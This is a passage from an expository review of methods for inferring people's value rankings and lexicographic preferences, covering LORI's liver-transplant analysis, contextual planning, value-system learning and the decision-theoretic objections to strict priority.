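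The main advantage of Guo and colleagues' method is speed. It solves a separate problem for each norm, using only the room's 225 squares. The obvious alternative, making context part of the state, multiplies the number of states. Five guests who each either want something or don't produce 32 contexts, which turn the 225 squares into 7,200 states. The work in each round of learning grows with the square of the number of states, so using six separate reward functions, one per guest and one for reaching the kitchen, cuts the work by a factor of about 170.

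The saving depends on the assumption that the agent's actions don't affect the context. Guests get thirsty whatever the waiter does. But a carer can phone for an extra colleague on a short-staffed morning, and a method that ignores this can't learn from the carer's decision to call.

The activation scores also differ from ranks. When the agent averages the reward functions, the scores are trade-off weights that vary with context. When it follows only the highest-scoring norm, it ignores the others even if options tie under that norm, whereas a priority ordering would use lower values to break the tie.

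### Acting on an ordering that changes

A machine that has an ordering for each context still has to plan ahead, because what it does in one context affects what it can do in the next. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) presents a planning method that divides the possible states into groups and uses a different ordering for each group.

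Their example is a car that can drive itself on larger roads but not on small ones. The plan should put a short journey first if the driver is attentive, and saving the driver effort first if the driver is tired. For each state, the method finds the best result achievable on the top objective, keeps only the actions that come close enough to it, and then does the same for the next objective. The permitted shortfall, called slack, works like a threshold but is measured relative to the best available action. They allowed ten seconds of slack on journey time, so that an attentive driver might still take a slightly slower road where the car could drive itself. On a map of Boston, the plan took a direct route for an attentive driver and a longer, self-driving route for a tired one.

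Wray and colleagues also proved that fixed trade-off weights can't always reproduce such a plan. In their counterexample, the right actions in two states require a weight of exactly one third on the first objective, and the right actions in two other states require exactly two thirds.

This method plans but doesn't learn, so someone has to supply the groups of states, the orderings and the slack. Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, showed how to use an expert's behaviour to infer which context applies in each state, given a list of contexts and the ordering for each. For each context, their method works out what the expert would do in every state if that context applied everywhere, and compares this with what the expert did. For example, if an expert steering an underwater robot takes a detour to avoid coral,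 the states where this happens fit a context in which protecting coral comes first.

In many states, two contexts lead to the same action, so the expert's behaviour can't show which of them applies. In these states, the method assigns the context that comes higher in a ranking, which the user also has to supply.

Rustagi and colleagues tested this with ten simulated expert journeys for each problem. With inferred contexts, the robot reached its goal 97.2 per cent of the time in the underwater task, 96.4 per cent in a warehouse task, and only 62.8 per cent in a taxi task. When they gave it the correct context for each location, it always reached the goal, partly because the method checks for conflicts between the plans for different contexts. For example, one plan can send the robot across a boundary and another can send it straight back. Without this check, the robot reached its goal only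 83 to 95 per cent of the time, even with the correct contexts.

### What each method must be told about the context

| Method | What it must be told | What it learns about context |
|---|---|---|
| Preference trees (Booth and colleagues) | a list of features that might matter | which features change the ordering, and how |
| Scenario-specific rulebooks (Chang and colleagues) | which scenario each judgement belongs to | an ordering for each scenario |
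| Calibrated features (Forsey-Smerek and colleagues) | the full state, without labels for the parts that are context | how the rest of the state changes each feature's relevance |
| Context-sensitive norms (Guo and colleagues) | the context, recorded separately from the task | when each norm applies |
| Contextual planning (Rustagi and colleagues) | the contexts and the ordering for each | which context applies in each state |
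| Conditional planning (Wray and colleagues) | the contexts, their orderings and where each applies | nothing |

Calibrated features need the least preparation because nobody has to say which parts of the state are context, but people have to answer questions about each feature as well as make choices. Preference trees can be learned from choices alone, but they can easily end up with the wrong feature, as happened with the buyer's five choices.

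All of these methods need data that include the relevant feature. Suppose the carer's unit is short-staffed on three mornings in ten, but the record leaves out staffing. The observer sees the patient dress herself on seven mornings and the carer dress her on three. Under the logistic choice model, the carer would appear to lean towards autonomy but often make mistakes, and the patient would have a 70 per cent chance of dressing herself on any morning. In fact the carer makes no mistakes, and the patient dresses herself exactly when the unit is fully staffed.

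## What if the values themselves must also be inferred?

Most of the methods so far assume that the observer has a list of values or features and can see how each option scores on them. Someone watching a carer has no such list, and if they write one that leaves out feeding the other residents, the greedy algorithm can fail for that reason alone. One solution is to search for the values and their ranks together, using only choices. Another is to ask people what each value means, then use their choices to work out how much each one counts.

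### How LORI works

Hüyük and colleagues take the first approach with Lexicographically-Ordered Reward Inference (LORI). It explains a person's choices with several reward functions, $r_1$, $r_2$ and so on, where $r_1$ has the highest priority. Each reward function stands for a value, and LORI has to infer what the function rewards.

Exact ties are rare in real data, and people are inconsistent. LORI therefore gives each reward a threshold $\varepsilon_i$ and a noise parameter $\alpha_i$, which works like $\alpha$ in the logistic choice model. When someone compares options $x$ and $y$ on reward $i$, either $x$ is significantly better, $y$ is significantly better, or there is no significant difference. The probabilities are:

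$$P(x \succ_i y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i\,(r_i(x) - r_i(y) - \varepsilon_i)}}$$

$$P(y \succ_i x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i\,(r_i(y) - r_i(x) - \varepsilon_i)}}$$

$$P(x \equiv_i y) = 1 - P(x \succ_i y) - P(y \succ_i x)$$

Option $x$ counts as better more than half the time only if its advantage is larger than $\varepsilon_i$. A larger $\alpha_i$ makes the threshold sharper. If $\varepsilon_1$ is zero, the first two probabilities add up to one, so the options never tie on the first reward and the lower rewards have no effect. LORI then reduces to the logistic choice model.

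The person chooses $x$ if it is better on the first reward, or if the two tie on the first and $x$ is better on the second, and so on down the ranks:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} P(x \succ_i y) \prod_{j<i} P(x \equiv_j y)$$

Suppose $\varepsilon_1$ is 0.1 and $\alpha_1$ is about 22, the values that Hüyük and colleagues used in a simulation. If two options have the same first reward, each has a 10 per cent chance of counting as better, and there is an 80 per cent chance that they tie and their second rewards are compared. If one option's first reward is higher by 0.2, that option has a 90 per cent chance of counting as better, and the chance of a tie falls to just under 10 per cent.

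As with a single reward function, fitting the model means finding the rewards and thresholds that make the observed choices most probable. Gradient descent does this by making many small adjustments that each improve the fit. The search includes every possible order of the rewards, so nobody has to specify which comes first. The noise parameters can be set to 1, since multiplying a reward and its threshold by the same number has the same effect as changing the noise.

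Thanks to its thresholds, LORI can also fit choices that form cycles.

Learning the values as well as their order adds a new kind of ambiguity. Suppose the carer hurries the patient out whenever the fire alarm rings. The top reward could be for keeping the patient safe or just for obeying alarms, and both fit the record equally well. They would lead to different choices if the floor were wet, because hurrying could make the patient slip.

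### A simulated cancer treatment

In the first experiment, simulated doctors decide at each of 20 steps whether to give a cancer patient a treatment such as chemotherapy. Treatment shrinks the tumour but lowers the patient's white blood cell count. The doctors' first priority is to keep the average count at five or above, and their second is to keep the tumour small:

$$r_1 = \min\{5,\ \text{average white cell count}\}, \qquad r_2 = -\,\text{average tumour volume}$$

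Because $r_1$ stops rising at five, the white cell count becomes inert once it is high enough, as safety did on the garden walk.

The doctors followed the best plan half the time and otherwise chose at random. A simulated expert then compared 1,000 pairs of the resulting treatment histories. LORI learned from these comparisons, as did T-REX, a similar method with only one reward function. Bayesian IRL learned from the doctors' treatment decisions instead. Hüyük and colleagues tested each method on 1,000 new comparisons and used its rewards to plan treatment.

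| Method | Expert preferences predicted | How often the expert preferred its plan to the doctors' |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL | 88.1% ± 0.95 | 65.6% ± 1.1 |
| T-REX | 89.1% ± 0.61 | 65.7% ± 1.2 |
| LORI | 92.4% ± 2.71 | 71.5% ± 3.8 |
| Best possible plan | – | 75.1% ± 1.3 |

LORI did best on both measures, but its results varied much more over the five runs. It led T-REX by 3.3 percentage points in prediction, and their error bars just touch. In direct comparisons, the expert preferred LORI's plans to T-REX's 69 per cent of the time, with an error of 15 points.

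The test also favoured LORI. The simulated expert chose according to LORI's own formula, so the result shows that LORI can recover a priority ordering when there is one, but does not show whether real doctors have one. Hüyük and colleagues also let LORI's rewards level off at a maximum, as the true $r_1$ does, while the other two methods had to use a plain weighted sum of cell count and tumour volume. Some of LORI's lead may therefore come from this cap rather than the ranking. A single reward function with a cap and a large weight on the white cell count would have been a fairer comparison.

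In another version, the expert had no priority ordering and weighted the cell count at 0.8 and tumour volume at 0.2. LORI predicted 96.9 per cent of preferences and T-REX 97.0 per cent, so allowing for a ranking that wasn't there barely reduced LORI's accuracy. Accurate predictions from LORI therefore aren't evidence that someone ranks their values. To find out whether they do, we have to look at the rewards and thresholds LORI finds, or check whether it predicts better than a good single-reward model.

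LORI can also handle a simple conditional ordering. In a third simulation, the priorities of effectiveness and side effects swapped at around age 40, and Hüyük and colleagues used LORI to estimate the age of the swap and how sudden it was. They had specified that age was the feature that mattered, so LORI didn't have to find the relevant part of the context.

### Liver transplants in the United States

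The second main experiment used real decisions from US transplant records, covering 3,942 donated livers and 4,070 patients who were on the waiting list in 2019. When a liver went to one patient, Hüyük and colleagues counted this as a preference for that patient over each of the others who could have had it. This gave 2,450,718 observed preferences.

They described each possible match by two numbers. *Need* depends on how long the patient would survive without a transplant, so a patient with 65 fewer days to live has 65 more days of need. *Benefit* is the number of extra days the patient would live with this particular liver. They estimated both using statistical models of survival. The two can conflict, because the sickest patient may not gain the most.

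T-REX found a single reward of $0.0086 \times \text{benefit} + 0.0137 \times \text{need}$. LORI found two:

$$r_1 = 0.0001 \times \text{benefit} + 0.0139 \times \text{need}, \qquad \varepsilon_1 = 0.8944$$

$$r_2 = 0.0562 \times \text{benefit} + 0.0002 \times \text{need}, \qquad \varepsilon_2 = 1.8830$$

The first reward depends almost entirely on need and the second almost entirely on benefit, so need comes first. Each day of need adds 0.0139 to $r_1$, so the threshold of 0.8944 is equivalent to about 64 days. Hüyük and colleagues put it at 65. If the patients' needs differ by more than this, the one in greater need is more likely to get the liver, however much more the other would benefit. If they differ by less, a large enough advantage in benefit can make the other patient more likely to get it. T-REX has no such threshold, and by its estimates about 104 extra days of benefit would make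 up for 65 days of need.

The cut-off is very gradual. If the other patient would benefit far more, a difference of 64 days gives the needier patient only an even chance of getting the liver, and a 90 per cent chance requires a difference of about 222 days. When two patients have exactly the same need, the fitted model treats them as tied on need only 42 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, noise makes one of them count as needier, so a patient who would benefit far more gets the liver only about 71 per cent of the time.

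A large enough benefit can also outweigh a small difference in need above the cut-off, because benefit has a tiny weight in $r_1$. An extra 1,000 days of benefit raises the cut-off by about seven days. The fitting procedure keeps every weight above zero, so LORI could not have found a first reward that ignores benefit completely.

The second threshold is harder to interpret. At face value, it means differences in benefit of less than about 34 days don't count. But under the formulas above, raising the last threshold can only make the observed choices less likely, because it makes a complete tie more likely and the records contain no ties. The best fit should therefore have a last threshold of zero. In the cancer simulation, Hüyük and colleagues broke complete ties at random, and doing the same when fitting the model would remove the problem.

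### Clinicians' values or the allocation rule?

The priority on need matches an existing rule. As Hüyük and colleagues explain, US livers are offered to patients according to their MELD score, which measures how sick a patient is but not how much they would benefit. Clinicians can then turn down an offer and wait for a liver that would suit their patient better, so benefit affects whether they accept.

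LORI found roughly the right structure without being told about the rule, which is a good sign for the method. But this doesn't show that clinicians rank need above benefit. Even if every clinician cared only about benefit and accepted any liver that would give their patient enough extra time, the sickest patients would still get the first offers, so the records could still show need coming first. Hüyük and colleagues attribute the preferences to the "allocation policy".

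The people who wrote the rule may not have ranked need above benefit either. They might have thought that benefit was too hard to estimate reliably, or that a score based only on sickness would be easier to defend. An observer would learn more about clinicians from the offers they accepted and refused, since they made those choices themselves.

The number of observations also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. There are about 620 preferences for each liver, but they all come from a single allocation, and whoever made it may not have compared the recipient with each of the other patients. Hüyük and colleagues don't report whether LORI predicts these allocations better than T-REX, so the support for a priority ordering comes mainly from the fitted numbers and their agreement with the rule.

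In both experiments, LORI built the values from two given quantities, which were cell count and tumour volume in the cancer simulation, and need and benefit in the transplant data. With only two candidates, $r_1$ is easy to recognise as need in the transplant data. If a neural network computed $r_1$ from hundreds of measurements, someone would still have to work out what it stood for.

### Learning what a value means

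In the transplant study, the researchers decided what "need" meant. A clinician might also count pain, or whether a patient can still care for a child. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this part of what has to be learned. The observer starts with the names of the relevant values, such as efficiency and sustainability for drivers, and then does two things:

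1. Learn each value's *grounding*, which is what it means in this domain. The result is a function that scores any course of action on that value.
2. Learn a person's *value system*, which is how much each value counts for them.

In the first step, people compare two courses of action on one value at a time. For example, they might say which of two routes is more sustainable, regardless of which they would rather take. Choices alone wouldn't be enough, because if someone always picks $a$ when $b$ and $c$ are also available, we learn that $a$ is best but not whether $b$ is better than $c$.

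People comparing two options also have to say *how much* better one is, since the second step adds the scores together. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if these judgements are exact, and a chain of comparisons links all the options, the learned scores can differ from the true ones only by a constant, which doesn't affect choices. They suggest that people who can't give such precise answers could rate each option on a scale instead.

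The second step uses IRL to find the weights that best explain a person's actions. The person's reward for each action is a weighted sum of the learned scores, like the earlier sum for the carer's three values.

This approach assumes that people in the domain roughly agree on what the values mean, but they may not. As Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out, fairness can mean balanced give and take, or an equal share of the work. Two carers who both put fairness first could make opposite choices, and a method that assumed a shared meaning would wrongly assign them different priorities.

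### Can it represent strict priority?

The method can't represent a strict priority among values, because it adds them up. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate this with a driver who considers efficiency twice as important as sustainability:

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

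The driver takes the motorway, even though the city route is better on efficiency, the more important value. A driver who ranked efficiency first would take the city route. A driver who weighted efficiency more than about 2.7 times as heavily as sustainability would also take the city route here, but a large enough gain in sustainability could still outweigh any given loss of efficiency for that driver.

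The model assumes one priority ordering, in which people's values as a group come before everything else. It weighs the values against each other, and other factors can matter only when options tie on the weighted total.

The first step doesn't require the second to use weights. An observer could learn from comparisons what safety, autonomy and saving time mean, then fit LORI's thresholds and ranks to the carer's choices. The rewards would then have names, unlike LORI's, and could have a strict order, which weights don't allow.

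### Firefighters and drivers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on two simulations. In the first, firefighters at a burning high-rise care about *professionalism*, which means following good practice, and *proximity*, which means saving as many lives as possible. These values conflict when a firefighter could evacuate people from a fierce fire but knows little about the state of the building.

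The method learned the meaning of each value from 10,000 comparisons. Under various weights, the learned meanings produced the same preferences between random courses of action as the true meanings more than 98 per cent of the time. The method then recovered each firefighter's weights almost exactly. For example, it estimated 0.401 and 0.601 for a firefighter whose true weights were 0.4 and 0.6.

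In the second simulation, drivers cross part of Shanghai's road network and care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The method learned the meanings almost perfectly, which was easy because each value was simply one of the three measurements it received. Its predictions of the drivers' routes were also perfect, but some of the weights were wrong:

| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
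|---|---|---|---|
| One driver's true weights | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Weights the method found | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

This driver doesn't care about sustainability. But roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so the method attributed some of the driver's preference for efficiency to sustainability. The carer's decision to take the lift was uninformative for the same reason. The method's error would matter if a new road were fast but used a lot of fuel. On random pairs of routes, the method mispredicted this driver's choice about 5 per cent of the time.

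The drivers always took the best route, which probably made the problem worse, because a range of weights can make the same route best. The firefighters chose partly at random but picked better actions more often, so how often they chose each action showed how strongly they preferred it.

Both tests were also easier than real observation would be, because the method received each simulated person's complete policy, meaning the probability of every action in every state. A real observer would have to estimate the policy from a limited record of behaviour, and might never see the states where two values conflict.

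### Train travellers in Switzerland

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, reports a test on real choices from a survey in which 388 Swiss travellers each chose nine times between two train routes. The method had to learn what three values meant and divide the travellers into groups that weighted those values differently. Time efficiency meant a shorter journey, and cost efficiency meant a cheaper one. A route was more comfortable if it had fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28 per cent of cases where a route was better on only one of these, the method was free to rank either route as more comfortable.

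With a single set of weights for everyone, the method matched 80.7 per cent of each traveller's choices on average, and it put 99 per cent of the weight on comfort. It is hard to believe that Swiss travellers care about almost nothing else. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that the result comes from the 28 per cent of cases where the method was free to define comfort. In those cases it could use price and journey time to score comfort, so a route could count as "comfortable" just because people tended to choose it. When the definition of one value includes the others in this way, a large weight on that value tells us little about priorities.

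Dividing the travellers into three groups gave more believable results and matched 84.5 per cent of choices. About 262 travellers put most weight on comfort, 88 on time and 38 on cost. Business travellers made up 23 per cent of the time group but only 9 per cent of all travellers, and shoppers were about twice as common in the cost group as overall. The method didn't use trip purpose to form the groups, so these differences are some independent evidence that the groups are real. They also fit a conditional ordering, in which the same person might put time first on a business trip and cost first when shopping. The survey can't test this because each traveller reported only one kind of trip.

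When Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues dropped the requirement that the values match their definitions, a single reward function matched 96.4 per cent of choices. But its scores for the three values agreed with those definitions only about half the time, no better than guessing. They conclude that the travellers' preferences are too complex for a weighted sum of a few simple values. Some of the gap may also come from a flexible model fitting noise in the choices.

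They give a small example of how the meaning of a value can determine whether any weights fit. We can adapt it to three trains. One is fast and expensive, one is slow and cheap, and the third is in between on both speed and price. A traveller prefers the fast train to the cheap one, and the cheap one to the middle one.

| Train | Speed | Cheapness, first scoring | Cheapness, second scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
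| Fast | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Cheap | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both scorings rank the trains in the same order on price. Under the first, weights of 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on cheapness fit the choices, giving totals of 0.6 for the fast train, 0.4 for the cheap one and 0.3 for the middle one. No weights fit under the second, because preferring the fast train to the cheap one requires more weight on speed, while preferring the cheap train to the middle one requires more weight on cheapness.

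A strict priority ordering doesn't fit under either scoring, because it ranks the middle train second whether speed or price comes first. But an ordering that puts speed first with a threshold of, say, 0.5 fits under both. The fast train wins on speed, and the other two are close enough in speed for price to decide between them. A method that uses only weights would miss this explanation and might change what "cheap" means to make its weights fit.

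### Groups and vectors of rewards

A later paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), extends the group approach to decisions that unfold over time. Its method learns one shared meaning for each value, then a set of weights and a plan of action for each group. In a simulation of 15 firefighters with five different value systems, the method usually found four groups and matched 96.8 per cent of the preferences not used in training. With 28 simulated car drivers and 14 value systems, it found between four and six groups and matched 90.8 per cent.

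Sometimes two groups had different preferences but the same best plan. This method could tell them apart, which an observer who only watched what they did couldn't have done, because the groups also compared courses of action they wouldn't have chosen.

*Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) deals with the more general problem of learning a vector of rewards, with one number for each objective. It gives conditions under which noisy comparisons identify the structure of these rewards, and bounds on how many comparisons an observer needs to approximate the Pareto front, the set of options that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. Knowing the front would narrow down what a person might choose, but it wouldn't reveal their priorities. A carer who puts safety first and one who puts autonomy first would both choose options on the front, though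 usually different ones.

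## Can a single reward function express a priority ordering?

A single reward function can reproduce a priority ordering exactly if every value is all-or-nothing and the person makes a single choice whose result is certain. The weights of 4, 2 and 1 that can reproduce a ranking of product features also work for the carer, with 4 points for being safe, 2 for respecting the patient's autonomy and 1 for saving time. The eight possible combinations then score from 0 to 7, in the same order as under S>A>T. For ten values, weights of 512, 256, 128 and so on down to 1 would do the same.

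Values that come in degrees are harder to prioritize with a single reward function. Suppose an option can save up to 60 minutes. If any difference in safety between two options is at least one point, a weight of more than 60 minutes per point keeps safety first. But if safety can differ by any amount, some differences will be too small to outweigh 60 minutes, whatever weight we choose.

No single reward function can always put safety ahead of saving time if both vary continuously. Options that are equally safe but save different amounts of time need different scores, so each level of safety needs its own range of scores. These ranges can't overlap, because a safer option must always score higher, and each range contains at least one fraction. But there are more levels of safety than there are fractions, so the levels can't all have separate ranges.

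### When rewards add up over time

Reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, so a reward function can violate the priority ordering even in the all-or-nothing case. Suppose the carer could leave the patient alone in the bath on Monday and use the time to lay out her clothes for the week. This loses 4 points for safety once and gains 1 point for saving time on each of five mornings. Leaving her alone therefore gets a higher total reward, although a carer who ranks safety first would never do it. If the weight on safety were raised to 1,000, 1,001 time savings would still outweigh it.

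Discounting doesn't solve the problem. Most reinforcement learning programs give later rewards less weight, for example by multiplying them by 0.99 for each day of delay. If saving time earns 1 point a day, saving it every day forever is then worth only 100 points in total, so a weight of 101 would protect the patient's safety today. But the program discounts safety too, so a loss of safety 500 days from now would count for about 0.66 points, less than the 1 point for saving time today.

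### The continuity axiom

The same problem arises in a single choice when outcomes are uncertain. With the original weights, a guaranteed time saving outweighs any risk to safety of less than one in four. A larger weight on safety lowers that threshold but never brings it to zero.

The general result comes from expected utility theory, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. They proved that someone whose preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms acts as if maximising the average of a single number, called utility. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state the axioms as follows:

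- *Completeness*: the person can compare any two gambles.
- *Transitivity*: if $p$ is at least as good as $q$, and $q$ as good as $r$, then $p$ is at least as good as $r$.
- *Independence*: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if $p$ is at least as good as $q$, and $q$ as good as $r$, then some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is exactly as good as $q$.

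Strict priority violates continuity. Let $p$ be a quick, safe morning, $q$ a slow, safe one, and $r$ a morning on which the patient is badly hurt. Under continuity, there must be some risk of injury at which the carer is indifferent between a quick morning with that risk and a slow morning without it. No such risk exists for a carer who puts safety first, because that carer prefers the quick morning if it carries no risk and the slow one if the quick one carries any risk, however small.

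In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that if we drop continuity but keep the other three axioms, the person still acts as if maximising an average, but utility is a ranked list of numbers. To compare two options, we average each number separately, compare the first averages, and move to the second only if the first are equal.

A ranked list of utilities also works better than giving the top value an infinite weight. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, imagines a doctor with three medicines that all cure a fatal disease but can trigger a fatal reaction. The risks are one in five, one in a hundred and one in ten million. If death is infinitely bad, any chance of it is infinitely bad, so the three medicines are equally bad. With ranked utilities, death can count as −1 on the top value. The medicines' expected utilities on that value are then −0.2, −0.01 and −0.0000001,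 so the doctor should give the third.

Hausner's result also limits what choices can reveal about lower values. Suppose the carer's utilities are $u_1$ for safety and $u_2$ for autonomy. We can replace $u_2$ with

$$u_2' = a\,u_2 + c\,u_1 + b$$

for any positive $a$ and any $b$ and $c$, and every choice stays the same. The second utility matters only when two options tie on the first, and then $c\,u_1$ is the same for both and cancels. So $c$ can even be negative. A carer whose second value is autonomy, and one whose second value is autonomy minus ten times safety, would always choose alike. No choice could show which is right, so an observer should not interpret the weight on safety inside the second reward. LORI's thresholds remove some of this freedom, because options can then tie on the first reward while still differing on it.

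### Ranked rewards over time

Shakerinava and colleagues extend Hausner's result to decisions that unfold over time. They add an axiom called memorylessness, under which past events don't affect a person's preferences about the future, except that some events end the story and make everything after them irrelevant. The utility of an event $e$ followed by a sequence of events $\tau$ is then

$$u(e \cdot \tau) = r(e) + \Gamma(e)\,u(\tau)$$

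This has the same form as an ordinary discounted total, except that $u$ and $r$ are ranked lists and the matrix $\Gamma(e)$ replaces the discount factor. The matrix can add multiples of higher-ranked utilities to lower-ranked ones, but not the reverse.

Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how many numbers the list needs. To get exactly two, Shakerinava and colleagues propose an axiom called Safety First. It singles out a disaster, $o^\dagger$, such that any chance of it is worse than every gamble without it. For all safe gambles $p$ and $q$, and every probability $\varepsilon$ above zero,

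$$\varepsilon\, o^\dagger + (1-\varepsilon)\,p \;\prec\; q$$

where $\prec$ means "is worse than". The person then acts to minimise the chance of disaster, and considers ordinary rewards only when two plans are equally likely to avoid it. Over time, an ordinary reward counts in proportion to the chance that no disaster follows it.

Their example is an agent that takes four steps between squares, where some steps carry a 10 per cent risk of disaster. From one square, the high-reward route is more dangerous, so the agent takes the other route. From another square, both routes are equally dangerous, so it takes the high-reward route. Safety determines the agent's choice only in the first square, although its values are the same in both.

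Planning with ranked rewards keeps some of the convenience of planning with one reward. If the agent discounts the future, it always has a plan that assigns one action to each state and is best from every starting point. But Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that strict priority suits only goals that people can't trade off, and that such goals may be uncommon in practice.

### Can the reward at least produce the right behaviour?

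In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) examine what a standard reward function can express. Such a function is *Markovian*, so the reward depends only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. Whether it can express a priority ordering depends on what we require it to do.

We can nearly always find a single reward function if it only has to make one plan score highest. We can give 1 point for whatever the carer would do in each state and 0 for everything else. This reproduces the carer's behaviour, but we can't learn from it why the carer behaves that way or what the carer would do in a different building.

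Skalse and Abate set a stricter requirement, that the reward put all possible plans in the right order. A learning program in a complex environment rarely finds the best plan, so the reward has to steer it towards the better of the plans it does find. They prove that if several rewards can be combined into one that meets this requirement, a weighted sum of them meets it. The result resembles a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, who showed that if a group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is, the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

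A priority ordering fails this test whenever at least two of its rewards matter and rank plans differently, unless one ranking reverses the other. Suppose two plans are equally safe, but one respects the patient's autonomy a little more. To prefer that plan, the reward function must give autonomy a weight above zero. But with any weight above zero, a large enough gain in autonomy outweighs a small enough loss of safety, and the carer can make the loss as small as we like by taking the unsafe option rarely enough.

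Most methods for learning rewards fit a single Markovian reward. Skalse and Abate conclude that these methods will often assume the wrong model of the person. They do not establish how much harm this does, and suggest working out the most an agent could lose by approximating several goals with one reward. The loss could be small in familiar situations, since the same plan may be best under both models.

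### The small-risks objection

Perhaps we shouldn't mind losing strict priority, because hardly anyone could live by it. Almost every act changes some risk slightly. We assumed that on the ordinary morning the patient was equally safe whether or not she dressed herself, but standing up to pull on a skirt might raise her chance of a fall by one in a million. A carer who ranked safety strictly first would then have to dress her every morning, and autonomy and saving time would never matter in any choice.

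Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that every way of applying lexical priority to risky choices faces a serious problem. His main example is the view that it is wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person, whatever the benefits. A court that refused to take any risk of punishing an innocent person could never convict anyone. If the rule applied only when the court was certain that the defendant was innocent, it would almost never apply, because almost nothing is certain.

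The remaining option is a limit on acceptable risk. Suppose the limit is 1 per cent, and two defendants each have a 0.9 per cent chance of being innocent. Each conviction is acceptable by itself, but together they carry a 1.8 per cent chance of punishing someone innocent, which is over the limit. Huemer finds it paradoxical that two acts could each be right whether or not one does the other, yet wrong together.

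Applying the limit to the whole series of acts would forbid a legal system that convicted a million people, each with a one in 100,000 chance of being innocent, because it would almost certainly punish someone innocent. Counting only the risks that each person has taken doesn't help either, because a juror who had already convicted someone with a 4 per cent chance of innocence would then need stronger evidence in the next trial than a juror who hadn't.

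### Do thresholds and slack answer it?

A threshold prevents trivial risks from determining every choice. If the carer ignores differences in risk below one in 100,000, she can let the patient dress herself again. Smith considers a similar repair, which he credits to Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2018). Before comparing options, one ignores any outcome whose probability is below a cut-off. A person who ranks saving a life above curing any number of headaches can then drive to the pharmacy for a friend's painkillers, despite a one in ten million chance of killing someone on the way.

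But Smith points out that a cut-off can permit uncomfortable choices. Suppose we have ten million identical-looking pills, one deadly and the rest painkillers. With a cut-off of one in five million, we may hand our friend a pill, because the chance of picking the deadly one is small enough to ignore. What we ignore also depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. If we list each pill separately, every outcome has a probability of one in ten million, and we would have to ignore them all.

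Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal instead of those that are sufficiently improbable. We might then ignore the crash, which would be an abnormal end to a short drive, but not the deadly pill, since picking it would be no more abnormal than picking any other pill.

Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, argues that any precise cut-off lets trivial differences decide the choice. Suppose a government treats 1,000 patients in intensive care as a catastrophe that no economic gain could justify risking. Its experts expect at most 999, so it plans not to lock down. Then another expert, the least reliable of them, predicts 1,000. If the government gives this prediction any credence, it must lock down whatever the cost. A cut-off on probability has the same problem, because a tiny change in an estimate can push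 a risk over the cut-off.

Stefánsson thinks that making the cut-off vague doesn't help much. Suppose one more patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe. The government can then accept a series of small increases in the number of patients, each in return for more money, and end up with an outcome it would reject in favour of the one it started with. This is the same kind of cycle as in Tversky's employer example. If the government instead refuses to choose in borderline cases, it may be left with no permissible option.

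These are objections to thresholds as a guide to what people *should* do. A rule that sometimes produces cycles may still accurately describe what people do. Stefánsson also accepts that putting catastrophes first could work well in practice when nobody can estimate the probabilities precisely.

Slack, the shortfall that Wray and colleagues allowed in planning, also stops trivial risks from deciding a choice, but the shortfalls can add up. If the carer accepts an extra one in a million risk in each of 50 choices a day, the extra risk over a year is nearly 2 per cent. We could limit the year's total instead, but the ranking then becomes a constraint, and Shakerinava and colleagues note that the best plan under a constraint may have to be random. For example, if a shortcut carries twice the remaining permitted risk, the carer might do best by tossing a coin to decide whether to take it.

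Huemer prefers to give up strict priority. If a harm that is sure to happen has weight $W$, a probability $p$ of that harm has weight $p \times W$. A very large $W$ still protects the top value in almost every serious conflict, but lesser values can outweigh a tiny risk to it. The drive to the pharmacy is then worthwhile if a death is less than ten million times as bad as the headache.

In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) defend absolute priorities using ordinary expected utility. Smith illustrates the approach with headaches. If one headache has a utility of −1, two have −1½, three have −1¾ and so on, no number of headaches ever reaches −2. A death at −2 is then worse than any number of headaches, although a small enough chance of death is better than one headache. The drawback is that the second person's headache counts half as much as the first person's,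 and the tenth person's counts for almost nothing.

If someone who knows about the risk drives to the pharmacy, an observer can therefore rule out a strict ranking with no threshold. The observer still cannot tell whether the driver is ignoring the risk or has weighed it and found it worth taking.

### Learning weights for norms

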